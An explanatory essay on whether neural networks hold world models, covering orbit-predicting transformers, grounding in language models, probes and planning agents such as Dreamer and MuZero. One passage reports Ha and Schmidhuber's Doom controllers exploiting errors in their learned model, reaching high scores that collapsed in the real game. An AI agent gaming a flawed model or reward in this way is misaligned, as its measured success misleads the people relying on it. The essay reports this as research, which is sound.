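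The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of the planets' coordinates at regular intervals. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then *fine-tuned* it (trained it further on a new task) to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that already used Newton's law should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly even for our own solar system.

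To see what law the network was following, they fine-tuned it to predict forces, using about 9,000 simulated systems, and then had a program search for a formula that fit its answers. Five samples of its answers produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. One left out distance and made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. As a control, they ran the same search on a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated the force from the two most similar cases. The search recovered Newton's law every time.

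One objection is that the network could not have known the masses. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's orbit round a heavy star hardly depends on that mass, so a perfect model of the orbit would leave it out. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning, so that the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was again wrong.

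They say that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If no short formula fits that function well, the search can return a different bad formula each time. The result shows that the fine-tuned network doesn't follow Newton's law, but the differences between the formulas are not good evidence that it contains several laws.

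*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), by Liu, Sanborn and other physicists and neuroscientists at Stanford, attributes the errors to how the 2025 study encoded positions. The study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The network starts with no information about which intervals are close together and has to learn this from examples. Liu and colleagues found that a linear function of the trained network's vectors for these tokens recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Calculating a force requires distances, which would be hard to get from positions this imprecise.

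They trained new transformers on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, with random noise added to make the networks more robust. When a network received the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), and the force less well (0.9). When it received only the last two, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse. The network that received more positions, which seemed closer to Kepler's account of orbits, made better predictions.

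The Newtonian half of this result is weaker than it looks. A network given two positions can work out where the planet would go next if it carried on in a straight line. Subtracting that point from the correct next position gives a quantity roughly proportional to the force, so a network that predicts well needs only this subtraction to get the force. Such a representation isn't emergent by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not change the activations to see whether either kind of network uses what the probes found.

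If the network with the longer view does fit ellipses, it would extend an ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions, much as Kelvin's tide predictor extends a curve fitted to past tides. Neither represents the pull of gravity. Someone who tried to work out the moon's force on the sea from the machine's pins would get nonsense, yet the machine is a model on the lenient reading of Craik's definition. A network that fails a test about forces may therefore still have a model in that sense, though the failure is evidence that it lacks one on the demanding reading.

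The 2025 network may not fit ellipses at all, so this comparison doesn't vindicate it. Its good predictions show that it has some method of continuing an orbit, but neither study has identified that method.

### A rule that prediction doesn't require

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds that make it easier to distinguish accurate prediction from knowledge of a world's structure. One has 1,024 places joined at random by two actions, left and right, and each action undoes the other. If going left from place 5 leads to place 812, going right from 812 leads back to 5. They trained networks on 95 per cent of the moves and tested them on the rest, each of which was the reverse of a move in the training data.

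In ordinary *next-state training*, a network sees every place along a path and predicts the next one. Networks trained this way learned all the moves they saw, but did no better than chance on moves they had not seen. Making the network 17 times larger, the world eight times larger or the training longer did not help. Networks with other designs also failed. They failed too in worlds where the order of two actions makes no difference, and in worlds where one action has the same result as two others in succession, just as a grandparent is a parent's parent.

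The researchers then used the same paths but hid the places in between. Given "5, left, left", the network had to name the final place without seeing the one it passed through. Average accuracy on unseen moves rose to 96 per cent across these three kinds of rule. Hiding the middle place probably helps because the network has to produce it internally and use it as the start of the next step. When every place is visible, a table with one row for each place and action is enough, and such a table needs no rule connecting left with right.

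The improvement has limits. No network learned that repeating an action a fixed number of times returns to the start, even when the training paths included complete circuits. Accuracy also fell when a conclusion depended on other unseen moves. In a world where the order of actions doesn't matter, networks trained on two-step paths were right on 95 per cent of moves that followed directly from the training data, 49 per cent of those that required inferring another move first, and 15 per cent of those that required one further stage of inference. Training on four-step paths raised the 49 per cent figure to 95 per cent.

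A network that explored a simulated house through images gave similar results. When it predicted each view in turn, it was 51 per cent accurate on moves that relied on steps having the same result in any order, compared with 44 per cent for simply shifting the picture. Hiding the views in between raised the network's accuracy to 93 per cent.

The taxi sequences didn't name the intersections along the way, and Othello records leave out the board. These omissions may be part of why both kinds of network learned more than a table of moves. But they can't be enough on their own, because the two networks trained on shortest routes had the same gaps in their data and ended up with much poorer maps, if they had maps at all.

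### From errors to the absence of a model

If we infer from a network's errors that it has no model, we assume that a network with a model would use it successfully in the test. People don't always use their models successfully, as Johnson-Laird's problems with two layouts showed. A taxi network can make a wrong turn because it doesn't represent the streets, because it has lost track of where it is or because it chooses badly between legal turns, and the route alone doesn't show which.

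The assumption is safer in some tests than in others. The unseen moves in Detkov and Thomson's test were single steps in a world the network had otherwise learned perfectly, so the network can't have failed by losing its place in a long sequence. Another network with the same design and the same paths succeeded once the middle places were hidden, so the first network didn't fail for lack of capacity. These results are good evidence that the first network had no usable rule connecting left with right, although Detkov and Thomson did not examine its activations. It still had correct answers for every move it had seen. It lacked one aspect of the world's structure, and Craik's definition applies to one aspect at a time.

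The kind of error can also be more informative than the number of errors. The taxi network's illegal turns were often legal at a similar intersection, which suggests that the network had a map but represented its position on it incorrectly. In Detkov and Thomson's worlds, 64 per cent of the wrong answers after next-state training were the place that a different action would have reached from the same start. No mistake about position would produce that pattern. The networks were in effect treating two actions as one, although the training data contradicted this almost everywhere.

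Some errors are ambiguous even when their pattern is clear. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello network to write out the board, and the boards it wrote often had wrong discs but the right legal moves. They inferred that such networks group positions by which moves are legal next and ignore other differences. The random-walk taxi network also gives similar vectors to intersections with the same legal turns, but it can still tell those intersections apart. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this grouping helps, because a network that mistakes one intersection for a similar one will usually still make a legal next turn, and can then recover its position from the previous few turns. Grouping alone therefore doesn't show that a network treats the things it groups as identical.

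In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about where three people are sitting. It solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4's activations, so nobody outside the company can check whether it failed to represent the arrangements or represented them and used them badly. Either way, its answers would mislead someone who relied on them, just as a passenger in the taxi would get lost whether or not the network had a good map.

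## Do language models model the world or only text about it?

Othello-GPT learned from accurate records of Othello games, but a large language model learns from text that people wrote, some of which is false. Its activations could match the world or only the way people write about it, and the two usually agree. For example, "Paris" is the city name that appears most often with "France", and Paris is the capital of France. Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney". A network that had learned only which names appear together could name the right capital for France and most other countries without representing where any government sits.

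If a language model's activations match the world, that may be only because they match text about it. Shea's imaginary rat raised a similar problem, because its brain connections matched both distances and light intensity.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In their thought experiment, which Iwan Williams retells, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and notices which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. Its replies are plausible even when the islander mentions coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal with one.

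The psychologist Stevan Harnad described an older version of this problem in 1990, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In his example, someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of a language they don't know finds only more words they don't know.

Some philosophers reply with Saul Kripke's theory of names. People can talk about Peirce while knowing almost nothing about him, because their use of his name goes back through other speakers to people who knew him. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words could refer to things in the same way. They may be right, but a word can refer to a thing without being a model of it in Craik's sense, as the word "Mars" in an almanac does.

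Craik's criterion doesn't require the octopus to understand English, either. Suppose one islander reports the height of the tide every hour. The octopus could predict the reports with a mechanism like Kelvin's two pulleys, without knowing that the numbers described the sea it lived in, and the mechanism would share some of the tide's structure. But if the islander slept at night and filled in the missing readings by repeating the last one from the evening, the octopus would have to predict the repeated number even as the tide changed. Training on text therefore doesn't rule out a model of the world, but it rewards accuracy about the world only where the text is accurate.

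### Colours, places and dates

Researchers noticed matches between language models and the world years before ChatGPT's release in 2022. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a small language model used to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen".

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether language models' activations for colour words reflect how similar the colours look. They gave three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts containing words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and compared the activations with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a standard system that describes each colour by three coordinates. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. Two methods of analysis found this match, which was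 modest but statistically significant.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia models. The probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of a place named in a prompt, or the date of a historical event named in one. Events fell in chronological order along one direction in the activations.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that this shows a *learned* world model, because they count a model as learned only if no equally simple function of the input yields it. Researchers have known since the 1990s that counts of which words appear near each other contain a rough linear picture of many relationships, including geographical ones. GloVe is a program that derives word vectors from such counts. In 2014 its designers compared it with a much simpler compression of the same counts, which did almost as well. The linear picture appears in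 the few directions along which the counts vary most, so it isn't just a result of having so many numbers that some formula is bound to fit.

### How counting words can produce a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out why this happens. They start with word embedding models, simple programs that give each word a vector using only how often pairs of words appear near each other. If *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together, and *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated, the pair's score is

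( *P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) ) / ½( *P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) )

The score is zero if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. The program chooses vectors so that multiplying two words' vectors number by number and adding the results gives a total as close as possible to their score.

In an invented example, the name of each of the four seasons appears near itself at three times the rate expected by chance, near the names of the seasons just before and after it at exactly the chance rate, and near the name of the opposite season at a third of the chance rate.

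| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearances near "spring", compared with chance | 3 times | equal | one third | equal |
| Score with "spring" | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Vector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

For spring and autumn, 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 gives −1, which is the correct score, and the other pairs also give the correct scores. The vectors lie on a circle in the order of the seasons, even though the program received only counts.

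Karkada and colleagues prove that a circle appears whenever words belong to a cycle and their scores depend only on how far apart they are in it. Month names in Wikipedia come close to meeting this condition. Years don't form a cycle, so their vectors lie along a curved line with two ends. For places, the strongest patterns change slowly across the map, for instance from one coast to the other, and a linear probe can combine a few of them to recover the coordinates. The theory predicts that doubling the number of patterns the probe uses should roughly halve the squared error for dates, whereas halving the error for places should take about four times as many patterns.

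The researchers compared these predictions with word embeddings and with the activations of large language models, and found good agreement. For the 48 contiguous American states, they calculated the patterns that would arise if how often two states' names appeared together depended only on the distance between the states' centres. They found similar patterns in a language model.

So a rough map in a language model's activations is weak evidence that the model has learned anything more than which words go together. But the map can still be of the world as well as of text. In another experiment, Karkada and colleagues took counts of how often 25,000 words appear together in Wikipedia and deleted every count for a pair of months. They left out "May" because it is also a common verb. The other months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears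 more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

People write about skiing in December because of the weather, so the time of year is a hidden cause of all these counts. The circle recovers that cause from its effects. Doodson's assistants did something similar when they extracted the moon's contribution from a list of water levels. But the hidden cause doesn't have to be real for the method to work. If enough people wrote about the provinces of an imaginary country, the counts would presumably yield a map of that country too.

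### Beyond word counts

Language models do more than count words. A word embedding gives "May" the same vector whether it is a month or a verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, a language model's activations for the months formed a better circle as they passed through the layers.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test, using speech addressed to children. Each word had one token for its appearance in a description of the surroundings and another for its use in speech. The researchers measured how much the first token helped a network predict the second. Early in training, the benefit depended on how often the two tokens had appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens, but later improvements did not follow these counts. The researchers concluded that the networks had come to rely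 on richer features. However, they counted only direct co-occurrences. The networks might still have relied on indirect ones, since the months kept their circular arrangement even without direct co-occurrences.

Tracking a situation as it changes is harder to explain by word counts. "She put the key in the box and then in the drawer" has the same words as "She put the key in the drawer and then in the box", but the key ends up in a different place. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave a language model descriptions of a series of actions in a small, restricted setting, and found that its activations represented the resulting situation. Probes recovered these situations from the activations much better than chance, though far from perfectly.

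Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a *local* world model, because there is no evidence that the language model uses it when processing text on other subjects. They suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. Such a representation is much more like the layout of cups and jugs that Johnson-Laird's listener builds than a map of the world's cities. It represents the situation a text describes, which differs from both the text and the world, since a text can say that someone put a key in a drawer when nobody did. Similarly, the listener's model of the table can be just as good if the table doesn't exist.

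### Does the network use the match?

Williams sets out what it would take to show that a language model represents the world by sharing its structure. He starts from the view, which Shea and others defend, that a match in structure counts as representation only if the system exploits it. A match between a model's activations and colours could be a coincidence. It could also exist only because the activations match how people use colour words, which in turn matches the colours. In that case, the match with word use might explain everything the model does.

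To rule out coincidence, researchers first have to show that later processing is sensitive to the relations among the activations. Many intervention studies change one activation and observe the output, which tests that activation but not its relation to others. Williams's best example of a test of relations is a 2024 paper by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They gave language models prompts that stated the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. Partway through processing, the leading candidate for the answer was "Poland". At certain layers, the network then added a particular vector to its activations, and the leading candidate became "Warsaw".

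The researchers extracted this vector and added it while the network was processing other prompts. The network then tended to name Beijing where it would otherwise have named China, and Mogadishu where it would have named Somalia. Adding the same vector seemed to lead from a country to its capital. Often the new answer rose in the network's ranking without coming first, and in 37 per cent of cases the vector had no effect. The method failed less often with some other relations, such as the one between a verb and its past tense.

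Williams speculates that the network works out the step from France to Paris and takes the same step from Poland. If so, the relation between the two vectors affects the answer, as sensitivity requires. But the added vector might instead act as a signal that the answer should be a capital, and the network might then get the name from a stored list of capitals. Merullo and colleagues' result would also fit that explanation, and the structural criterion is meant to exclude stored lists.

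Sensitivity alone does not determine which outside structure matters. A frog's brain might be sensitive to distances between its own states, and those distances might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches its food. Williams therefore requires the system's success to depend on the match with the thing it supposedly represents. To apply this requirement to a language model, we need to know what counts as success for it.

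### If Poland moved its capital

Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it. People keep writing that the capital is Warsaw, and a language model that hasn't been retrained keeps outputting the same answer. The model is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but it does as well as before if its task is to predict what people write. Nothing inside the model has changed, so we cannot determine from its activations which of these is its task.

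Williams looks for the answer in the model's training. He follows Shea, who identifies an animal's task by what made its behaviour persist. A frog snaps at small dark things in the air, but the habit survived because those things were usually flies. So the frog's task is to catch flies, and the frog fails if it swallows a speck of dirt.

If a training text says something false, next-token training rewards the model for predicting the falsehood. By Williams's argument, a model with no other training has the task of producing probable text, so "Warsaw" still counts as a success. Most chatbots then go through further training, in which people choose the better of two answers. A second network learns to predict these choices, and its scores guide further changes to the language model. The raters may have instructions to prefer honest and helpful answers, in which case they reject false answers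 because they are false. This training can give the model the task of answering truthfully, and "Warsaw" would then count as a failure.

The contrast between the two kinds of training seems too sharp. Raters who hadn't heard about the move would also prefer "Warsaw", so training on their preferences rewards what they believe. Williams could reply that the raters' beliefs shaped the model because they were mostly true, as dark specks shaped the frog because they were mostly flies. But what people write about capitals is mostly true too, and models learned to say "Warsaw" because Warsaw was the capital. Raters do try to pick the true answer, and nothing in next-token training corresponds to that. This difference may make world-directed tasks more likely after training on raters' preferences without ruling them out after next-token training.

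Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training on human preferences gives a language model's internal states the function of representing the world, and that next-token training alone may do so in limited domains. They also argue that giving a system cameras or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for its states to represent the world.

Williams also distinguishes the task of the whole model from the tasks of its parts. A model that only has to produce probable text could still do so by first representing the facts. For example, if prompted to write like someone who is bad at geography, the model might start from a country's true capital and then replace it with a plausible mistake. It might instead go directly from one set of names to another, and only an experiment on the model could show which it does.

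### Separating the two matches

Such an experiment is possible because text and the world don't match perfectly. Williams suggests using countries whose best-known city is not the capital, such as Australia (Sydney) and Nigeria (Lagos). Researchers would change a model's activations to fit the true pairs of country and capital more closely and, separately, to fit the pairs of country and city names that appear together most often in text. If the model relies on a representation of the real capitals, the first change should improve its performance more. Better performance would mean higher probabilities for the words that actually follow in text if the model has had only next-token training, and more true answers if it was trained on human preferences.

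Yida Chen and colleagues had already done part of this in 2023. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the values the probes associated with a city's true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

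This is evidence that the models use something like a map. But Williams points out that neither model was trained on human preferences, so by his argument Chen and colleagues should have judged them by the probability of the text, not by the true answer. They also made no comparison with the pattern of word use. A city's position is related to the words that appear near its name, so pushing the activations away from the true position may have disrupted their match with both the position and the word use.

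A probe meant to detect truth can easily pick up a feature of the text instead. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, then tested them on negations of the same statements. Millière and Buckner report that the probes did worse than chance. They may have learned to recognise simple positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia, which happened to be the true ones. A probe that finds cities or dates needs a similar check, on cases where the usual wording doesn't match the facts.

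Williams published the paper in *Mind & Language* in 2026. In the abstract given on PhilPeople, Williams still calls representation of the real world "a live empirical possibility" for models trained only on text, and adds that establishing this would require ruling out less ambitious accounts of what the models represent.

### How much should a world model have to do?

İlker Yildirim and L. A. Paul proposed a definition that many philosophers now start from. It says that a world model must preserve the structure of things in the real world and affect behaviour by allowing accurate planning and successful action. Millière and Buckner adopt a minimal version, in which the system's success at its task must depend on this match in structure. They think Othello-GPT meets this standard, but that it is more controversial whether ordinary language models meet it for the real world. They also ask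 whether a world model should be consistent across its whole domain and whether the system should be able to run it offline. Either requirement would make the standard harder to meet.

Researchers may be able to find out whether a mistake comes from misrepresentation by reading a model's activations and then changing them. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether a probe reads the subject as plural, then change the activations so that the probe reads it as singular, and see whether the verb changes. The same method could work for a mistake about the world. If a model said Perth was in New Zealand, researchers could check whether a probe also placed it there, and whether changing the activations to place Perth in Australia corrected the answer.

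According to Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state is part of the mechanism producing that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances. Yetman doesn't require the behaviour to succeed, because someone who consistently used a map of Toronto the wrong way round would get lost every time but would still have a map of Toronto.

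This is a reasonable objection to tying representation to success on every occasion. It has less force against Williams, who asks what a system's past success depended on. People would have stopped making maps if everyone had used them the wrong way round. Dropping success as a condition also makes it harder to decide whether a model represents text or the world. When a model answers "Warsaw", its behaviour is related to both a city and a word, and Yetman's conditions could hold for both. Yetman leaves this question open and argues for the more basic claim that representations, not just memorised tables, drive some of what language models do.

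Millière and Buckner agree that language models aren't lookup tables. They describe a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds conversations by finding each input in a gigantic database of possible exchanges. Language models memorise some of their training text, but they also write sentences that it doesn't contain, and their capacity to memorise is limited. Millière and Buckner also reject the argument that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else, which they call the "redescription fallacy". The goal of training doesn't fully describe what training produces. The ball network, for instance, also came to compute speed. The training goal therefore doesn't rule out a world model, but this doesn't show that a language model has one.

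### What the critics' examples show

Yetman counts Gary Marcus among the sceptics who believe that a language model does not think, however well it performs, because it succeeds in the wrong way. This claim is about how the models work, so experiments on their activations test it better than exam results do.

Mitchell has put more weight on behaviour. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), like several other groups, gave language models small variations on familiar problems. People find these variations easy, but the models often did much worse on them than on the originals, which suggests that they had relied on patterns specific to the familiar versions. Millière and Buckner add that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. However, the study they cite for these failures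 is from 2023, two years before the mathematical results, so it cannot show that the same models do both.

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, gives later examples. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored as well as the top 0.1 per cent of American high-school students on a difficult mathematics contest but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got every question right on the same contest but scored below 75 per cent on one for third and fourth graders. Such uneven results are a good reason not to infer a general understanding of a subject from a high score. But OpenAI has since released newer models, and a failure by o1 or GPT-5.2 is no evidence that those models would fail too. Success at tic-tac-toe wouldn't prove much either, since a lookup table is enough for perfect play.

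Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, bases his main argument on the fact that children and animals reason about the world before they have language, or without ever having it. Mice have brains about a thousandth the size of ours and no text to learn from, yet they can move about, handle objects and cope with new situations. Tenenbaum thinks that brains are built from the start to model the world, and that language then makes these models far more flexible. He distinguishes knowing the rules of a language from being able to use it to think about causes, objects and other people. Even GPT-2, a small and early language model, predicts some of the human brain's responses to sentences, but models of this kind do much worse on tasks that require this kind of thinking.

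This is strong evidence that a mind can model the world without language. A system might still learn such a model from language, because the people who wrote the text had models of the world and their sentences reflect them. Tenenbaum's objection is partly about efficiency. He expects systems that learn everything from patterns in data to need far more data, and to generalise unpredictably beyond it.

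His alternative, a system that Lio Wong and colleagues designed with him, uses a language model only to translate sentences into a *probabilistic program*, a piece of code that describes possible situations and how likely each one is. A separate procedure then works out what follows from the program and revises the probabilities as new sentences arrive. Because this system's model of the world is written out in code, researchers can read which objects and causes it includes without using probes, and compare them with the world.

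## Do networks use their models to try out actions before taking them?

Craik's small-scale model includes the organism's own possible actions, so the organism can try out several and choose the best before it moves. The experiments on board games, taxi routes and text don't settle whether any network does this. Othello-GPT represents the current board and the taxi network represents its current corner, but either could do its task without comparing the outcomes of different actions. Engineers have built other systems to make such comparisons, and researchers have found signs of planning in a few networks that nobody designed to plan.

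### The planning loop

Systems that plan with a learned model usually encode the current situation as a list of numbers, use the model to calculate where each possible action would lead, score the results, carry out the best-scoring action, and repeat. Training a system this way is called *model-based* reinforcement learning. A *model-free* system learns which actions work without a separate part that predicts their effects.

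Suppose a tram is 10 metres from its stopping mark and moving at 4 metres a second. Each second, the system can either wait or brake, which cuts the speed by 2 metres a second. Its model predicts the next distance by subtracting the new speed from the current distance.

| Plan | After 1 second | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake, brake | 8 m | 8 m | 8 m | 8 m |
| wait, brake, brake | 6 m | 4 m | 4 m | 4 m |
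| wait, wait, brake, brake | 6 m | 2 m | 0 m | 0 m |

The third plan stops at the mark, so the system waits for one second, measures the tram's real position and repeats the calculation. How well this works depends on how accurately the model predicts the effects of the actions. If frost has halved the effect of the brakes and the model doesn't account for it, the system will still wait for two seconds, and the tram will pass the mark.

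A system can also use its model offline, before it has to act. A driver who has practised hundreds of stops in a simulator can brake at the right moment without working anything out. Engineers can likewise run a model forward many times during training and use the results to improve a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action directly. The tram's loop differs because it tries out alternatives at the moment of decision, as Craik's organism does.

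### Learning to play inside a model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent from three parts. One network compressed each image from a video game into a short list of numbers. A second network used its memory, the current list and the agent's action to predict the next list. The third part, a very simple controller, chose the action.

In a car-racing game, the controller had only 867 weights. It averaged 632 points with just the compressed image and 906 when it also received the second network's memory. A score of 900 counts as solving the game. The controller never tried out a turn before making it. The memory already contained information about what was likely to come next, and the controller used it immediately. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to a baseball batter, who has no time to plan a swing. A predictive model can therefore improve decisions even when it isn't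 used to try out actions first.

Their second experiment did use the model in place of the game, a scene from *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to stay alive. The researchers first trained the second network to predict the player's death as well as the next image. They then tried many versions of the controller inside the model, kept changing the most successful ones, and tested the result in the real game. The best controllers survived for about 1,100 time steps, and solving the task required 750.

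Some earlier controllers had survived by exploiting the model's mistakes. They moved in ways that stopped the monsters from ever throwing a fireball or made fireballs vanish in the air, which never happens in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made such exploits harder by adding randomness to the model's predictions.

| Randomness setting | Average survival in the model | Average survival in the real game |
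|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 steps | 193 steps |
| 0.50 | 2,060 steps | 196 steps |
| 1.00 | 1,145 steps | 868 steps |
| 1.15 | 918 steps | 1,092 steps |
| 1.30 | 732 steps | 753 steps |

At the lowest setting, controllers nearly always survived to the 2,100-step limit inside the model, but in the real game they did slightly worse than random play, which lasted 210 steps. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the case to show that an agent trained inside a network adapts to that network's quirks.

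Trying out actions is a much harder test of a model than forecasting. A forecasting model is applied to situations as they arise, so rare mistakes do little harm. But a search for the best action favours actions that the model scores too highly, so it may choose one because the model is wrong about it.

### Dreamer, V-JEPA and Genie

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the Dreamer agents, which also learn by practising inside a model. *DreamTest* (2026) explains how the earlier versions do this. During training, one part of the network estimates the hidden state of the game using the current image, and another learns to predict that state without the image. The second part can then produce a sequence of states from a series of actions, without any images.

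*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play *Minecraft* from 2,541 hours of recordings without playing the game during training. Its task was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent first learned to imitate the recorded players and then practised inside its model. In 1,000 games of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of games and an iron one in 29 per cent, but found diamonds in only 0.7 per cent. An agent based on Google's Gemma 3 and trained only by imitation made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games.

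Practice inside its model raised Dreamer 4's success rate and made it faster. This is good evidence that the model predicts many effects of actions correctly, because practice with a badly wrong model would probably have made the agent worse, as it did in *Doom*. After training, Dreamer 4 chooses actions without first trying them out in the model, so it resembles the driver who has practised in a simulator.

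The researchers also tested the model without the agent by having a person play inside it and attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person completed 14 of them in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier model of the same game. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that nobody had built. It was continuing a typical video instead of predicting the effects of the player's actions.

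Hafner and colleagues found that their network needed surprisingly little data to learn the effects of actions. They trained versions on all the video but included the players' key presses for only 100 hours of it. By two measures of image accuracy, these versions achieved 85 and 100 per cent of the improvement they would have gained from all the key presses. In another test, the researchers included key presses only for the ordinary part of the game world, with its forests and oceans. The network still achieved 76 and 80 per cent of the improvement in two other regions with different scenery, so it had not just stored a result for each familiar scene. But it keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause. Nobody in these tests examined how its activations represent a block or a wall.

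Errors also build up when a model runs on its own predictions, since each step starts from the previous prediction, including any error in it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) lists this among the main limits of the Dreamer approach.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 tries out actions in its model each time it has to choose one. It predicts a compressed representation of what a camera will see rather than the image itself. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach a second version the effects of a robot arm's movements. To have the arm move an object, a person shows the system a picture of the desired result. The system predicts where different movements would lead and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture. It could pick up and place objects in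 two laboratories where it had not been trained. This is the process Craik described, carried out by a physical machine, though for short tasks with a visible goal.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes a user can explore, but it has no goals and chooses no actions, so a person or another program has to try out the actions. Hafner and colleagues report that such models handle varied scenes and simple interactions but still struggle with the exact physics of objects. Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" command, which leaves out most of the actions an agent in *Minecraft* would need to compare.

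### MuZero and the rules it invents

Calling part of a system a "world model" doesn't show that it shares the structure of the world. Li and colleagues note in a footnote that the networks Ha and Schmidhuber called world models don't necessarily contain one under Li and colleagues' definition, which requires that a simple function can recover the state of the world from the activations. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the clearest case.

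*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that plans using three networks. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third estimates how well the game is likely to go from a given state and which moves look promising. The program uses these networks to explore hundreds of possible continuations, mostly ones that look promising, before it makes a move.

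Training improves only the predictions of reward, value and move choice. A hidden state doesn't have to match the true state of the game, or even contain enough information to reconstruct the board. As Schrittwieser and colleagues put it, the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make planning most accurate. In the tram example, such a model could use the same hidden state for every case in which the tram can no longer stop in time, whether it will overshoot the mark by one metre or fifty.

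Merging those cases is compatible with Craik's definition, because a model only has to match in the aspects that matter. But MuZero's training also leaves out a more basic requirement, that its hidden states keep step with the game as the clock's hand does with the hours. This would mean that encoding the board after a move gives the same hidden state as encoding the board before the move and then running the second network. The training never compares these two states, only the predictions made from them.

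MuZero nevertheless played Go, chess and shogi as well as its predecessor AlphaZero, which had the rules built in. In Go, it did as well as a program that searched using the actual rules, even when both searched about 100 times longer per move than MuZero had in training. In Atari video games, extra search helped much less, and MuZero played well even when it skipped the search and took the action its network initially rated highest.

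To see what the second network had learned, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained versions of MuZero with an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. For Go and Gomoku (a five-in-a-row game played with stones), the pictures matched the real boards well after a few imagined moves but became blurred after 20. For Atari games the pictures were worse, and small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout often disappeared.

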